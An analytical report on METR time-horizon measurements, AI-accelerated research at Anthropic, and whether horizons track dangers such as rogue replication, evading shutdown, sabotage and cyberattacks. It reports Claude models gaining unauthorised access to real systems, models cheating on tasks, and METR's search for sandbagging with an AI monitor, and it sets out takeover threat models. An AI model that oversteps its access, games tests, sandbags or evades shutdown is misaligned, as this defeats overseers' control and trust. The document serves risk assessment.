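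The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier progress was slower than it should have been or looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate its acceleration.

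METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these polls little weight. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

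Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important step in the argument, concluding that AI caused the faster progress, although the redactions do not show that METR's conclusion is wrong.

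Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that step. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but companies also use compute to test ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A rough check with Greenblatt's exponents gives a similar answer. If labour and experimental compute grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

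Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold very soon. She argues from METR's findings that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

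### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments is unchanged, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much effective labour.

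Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the speed-up initially required at four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the required speed-up must by now be about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. A tenfold speed-up means that researchers get as much done as if they could do everything, including thinking, reading and typing, ten times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower mainly because it is the speed-up needed to double the pace of research alone, without making up for steady growth in training compute.

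If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces still better AI, the acceleration compounds. Cotra calculates that, naively extrapolated, this would lead to superintelligence within a year. That result depends on the speedup continuing, and one doubling of the pace doesn't show that another will follow.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. Davidson now thinks AI will fully automate AI research much sooner, since it is already better at the work than expected and improving faster. The evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence is weaker, in Davidson's view, because that depends on three links:

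1. Better AI has to provide much more research labour. Davidson thinks recent experience supports this strongly.
2. More labour has to speed up research even if compute doesn't grow faster. Davidson takes the doubled pace as evidence against an immediate bottleneck, but thinks one could still appear later.
3. More research effort has to keep producing better AI. Davidson is only slightly more confident of this than before.

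Tadepalli's argument bears on the second link. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, the doubled pace doesn't show what extra labour can achieve without that compute. The loop could then run only as fast as the company could buy chips or take them from other uses. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining explosion.

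Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

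This claim is partly about a different kind of speed. Cotra and Davidson ask how fast AI itself will improve, and it could improve very quickly inside a few companies while hospitals and governments took years to adapt. The gap between checkable and open-ended work challenges them more directly, because AECI measures mostly checkable work and research needs both. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) presents early evidence from Epoch AI that suggests the answer is no.

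### What horizons add to direct measures

METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so it leaves out the slower growth earlier in the horizon record, which goes back to 2019. Horizon growth sped up in 2024, before AI was doing much AI research, so a falling doubling time can have causes other than AI contributing to AI research.

Horizon measurements also gave an earlier warning than METR's report on Anthropic. In March, eight months before that report, Cotra raised a forecast for 2026 because of Opus 4.6's horizon result. Outsiders can measure the horizon of any model they can run, while the Anthropic assessment took eleven weeks and needed the company's permission.

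However, the horizon trend shows no sign of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Horizons doubled no faster in the year to November 2026 than in the previous 20 months. But the trend covers several companies, and METR also found less acceleration on AECI when it included models from all developers.

Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much less plausible. If companies increasingly use their best models for research before releasing them, a chart of public models will show an acceleration late.

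A horizon also describes one agent, or a small group working as one, rather than a company's whole workforce of agents. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a model may get far more research done than one that runs ten, but the model's horizon on METR's chart would be the same. The tasks behind the chart are mostly checkable, and they don't show whether agents can choose which experiments should get compute. To track these parts of takeoff, evaluators need records of how much compute companies give to agents and which research decisions people still make.

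## Whether horizons track the dangers of autonomous AI

METR has also used horizons to argue that particular models were safe. The concern is that an AI acting on its own might copy itself onto computers outside human control and keep running there, sabotage the company that built it, carry out a long cyberattack, or automate AI research without oversight. Each looks like a long project, and a model that fails most day-long tasks seems unlikely to manage one. METR relied on this reasoning in 2025 but much less in 2026, when horizons became too long to support it.

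### METR's argument from short horizons

METR made the argument for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In the November report, METR considered two abilities that it saw as precursors of an AI takeover. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people, keeps them and evades shutdown. METR thought the risk of a takeover was probably low if AI had neither ability, though there might be other paths to one.

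GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so METR also wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the next six months. It resampled its data many times, calculated the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons from each sample, and projected the horizon forward. To be cautious, it assumed that OpenAI had already had an equally good model for 60 days. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of projecting the trend would give horizons below 20 hours, and it judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

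Its reasons had to do with reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five, so it would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, and people would have to check its work. METR estimated that reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas. Someone who has to do that for all their code can't work ten times as fast, even if the AI does everything else instantly. Rogue replication seemed harder still. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems were still making catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and a rogue AI would have to run complex operations while the police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

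METR therefore still considered a 20-hour horizon safe, and danger might begin well above it. For GPT-5, METR had set the limit differently, covering any further development no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, which had lengthened the horizon by only about half. METR later called this kind of limit circular, because it depends on the assumption that the next models will be only slightly better, and switched to a limit based on time.

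The projection soon looked less extreme than METR had intended. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of around 16 hours in April. METR had made the projection only for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic, which makes both Claude models, had already reached the supposed worst case. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is twice the level that METR had called safe, so the argument can't be applied to it unchanged.

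### Where the argument can fail

A 50% success rate is a strange threshold for an act that would be catastrophic if it succeeded once. On METR's success curve, with a slope of 0.86, an agent with a 20-hour horizon has about a 14% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month. The Weibull curve gives 8%, and a constant hazard gives 0.3%. These figures extrapolate far beyond the tasks used to fit the curves, and METR expects agents to do worse in the real world than on its tasks. Still, whether a 20-hour horizon rules out a month-long project depends heavily on the curve's shape at task lengths nobody has measured.

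Some dangerous acts are also short. Anthropic defines sabotage risk by whether an AI's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such a contribution could be a small change to important code, which a person might make in a few minutes. The damage depends on what the code is for and who checks it. METR left general sabotage of AI companies out of its November report because it had trouble deciding which kinds to cover.

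Long plans can sometimes be divided among many agents, so a short horizon for one agent is weaker evidence about what thousands of copies can do together. But an attack is harder to divide than a software project, because a failed piece can alert the targets before the agents can redo it.

Human help weakens the argument further. Suppose an attack has six stages and an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each. Alone, it would complete all six less than 2% of the time. With an accomplice who could finish any stage it failed, it would always succeed, and the accomplice would do only three stages on average. METR's 2025 argument was about AI acting alone, and its report explicitly excluded misuse by people.

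The dangers also depend on skills that METR's suite hardly tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents as significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at software projects that are easy to check. The AI security company Irregular found a similar gap in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded at every task in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. It scored only one point higher than the older model at evading detection, 52% compared with 51%.

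If agents lack a skill that a dangerous act requires, a software horizon overstates the danger, which is the safer mistake. It could understate the danger if agents are better at some dangerous skill than at software in general. METR's argument assumes that software is one of the things agents do best, so it would need a separate check for any field where they do better.

Finally, a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked for this in the written reasoning from 81 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor, which had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, flagged seven of the 51 runs it reviewed. People checked all seven and found that they were false alarms. OpenAI also assured METR that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or directly pressured the model during training to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these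 assurances.

METR also thought the model was too unreliable to deceive its testers skilfully without leaving traces. This argument is partly circular, because the evidence of unreliability includes the test results that sandbagging would have distorted. The horizon also agreed with the long-term trend, other benchmarks and OpenAI's own expectations, which was some further evidence against sandbagging. METR had used the same kinds of checks on GPT-5, and acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

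### Ability, intent and opportunity

Short and long horizons are not equally informative about risk. For a particular harmful act, we can write the risk from an autonomous AI as

risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if it tries)

If there is only a 1% chance that an AI is able to cause a given harm, the risk that it will do so can't exceed 1%, whatever its aims and however poor the safeguards. If the chance is 90%, the risk could be anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on those aims and safeguards. A long time horizon is evidence that the AI is able to cause the harm, but it doesn't show whether the AI would try to or whether the safeguards would stop it.

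"Tries" has to be read broadly, because an AI can do harm without meaning to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A horizon could have shown that the models were capable of such an attack, but not that the test environment was connected to the internet.

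### What METR turned to in 2026

METR's later assessments cover all three factors. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November announced a plan to assess each AI company as a whole instead of one model at a time. The first such assessment covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

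It judged ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, the companies' accounts of how they used agents, and public information about what AI had done in practice. It also considered "absences of evidence", meaning the lack of signs one would expect if the models were more dangerous than they appeared.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

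That finding falls within the six months in which METR had said rogue replication by OpenAI's models was very unlikely. The two conclusions are compatible, because starting a few agents on a company's own computers is much easier than acquiring and defending computers elsewhere. But the best public models then had horizons of about 12 hours, so a less severe form of the danger had become plausible at horizons below the 20-hour limit.

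Horizons remained supporting evidence. For its March 2026 review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the model's horizon alongside Anthropic's own reports, outside research and unpublished test results. METR had not measured the horizon for that purpose, but used it to form an impression of the model's abilities and tendency to cheat. METR's separate *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

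A safety limit set in hours can be fragile, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's time horizon was above or below 20 hours depending on how METR treated its cheating. METR therefore relied on other evidence to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR still thought catastrophic risk was limited mainly by what models could do, but it expected their aims to matter more as their abilities improved.

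Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also based a low risk estimate mainly on models' limited ability, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their best guess in METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But they found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of that report.

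A risk estimate that depends on models having limited ability goes out of date quickly. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons more than double between mid-July and the end of November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document under review, bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. Most of the other claims concern harmful aims and safeguards, which time horizons cannot measure.

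METR now recommends three kinds of evidence in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The first covers a company's internal incidents and whether its training might suppress signs of worse misalignment. The second covers whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm. The third is a measure of how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. METR tried to infer this speedup from horizons in 2025 and estimated it more directly at Anthropic in 2026.

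### Horizons on cyber tasks

Researchers have measured horizons more directly for cyberattacks than for any other danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. Just over a third of the tasks have completion times measured with experts, and the rest have estimated times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

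AISI also calculated the growth of METR's 80% software horizons, for comparison:

| Measurement | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks, estimate from November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI cyber tasks since late 2024, estimate from February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| METR software tasks since late 2024, without Claude Mythos Preview | 4.2 months |
| METR software tasks since late 2024, with Claude Mythos Preview | 4 months |

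Leaving out any single model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. The similar pace on two separate suites supports the idea that software horizons indicate something about cyber ability. But METR's suite also has cybersecurity tasks, so the two suites include some of the same kinds of task.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then greatly exceeded the cyber trend and nearly exhausted the suite, which has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the token limit.

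AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an attacker must work through in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a harder one, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

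In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two models had broken into it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
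| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Extrapolating the earlier cyber trend would have underestimated this result. Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, and doubling that every 4.7 months gives about two hours by November 2026. If the 50% horizon were four to six times as long, as on METR's tasks, it would be 8 to 12 hours. Even the faster model spent a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy, and a person would probably need longer, since agents usually work faster than people. Part of the gap comes from the token limit. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and found that more would probably still help.

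Zero Energy is a single task, so it can't provide a time horizon by itself. Twelve successes in a row suggest a success rate of at least 78% on that network, but they don't support the same estimate for other networks. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In a separate test, Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

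The jump on this attack from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every run with GPT-6 Astra still matters for anyone using horizons as a warning, because METR found no break in the horizon trend in November. A horizon averages over many tasks, so it can grow steadily while individual abilities appear abruptly. It also wouldn't register the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on this network, because both always succeeded, but defenders would have about a third as long to respond to the newer model.

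OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyberattack risk if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. This safety threshold doesn't mention task length. AISI considered its results consistent with a "Critical" rating for both models.
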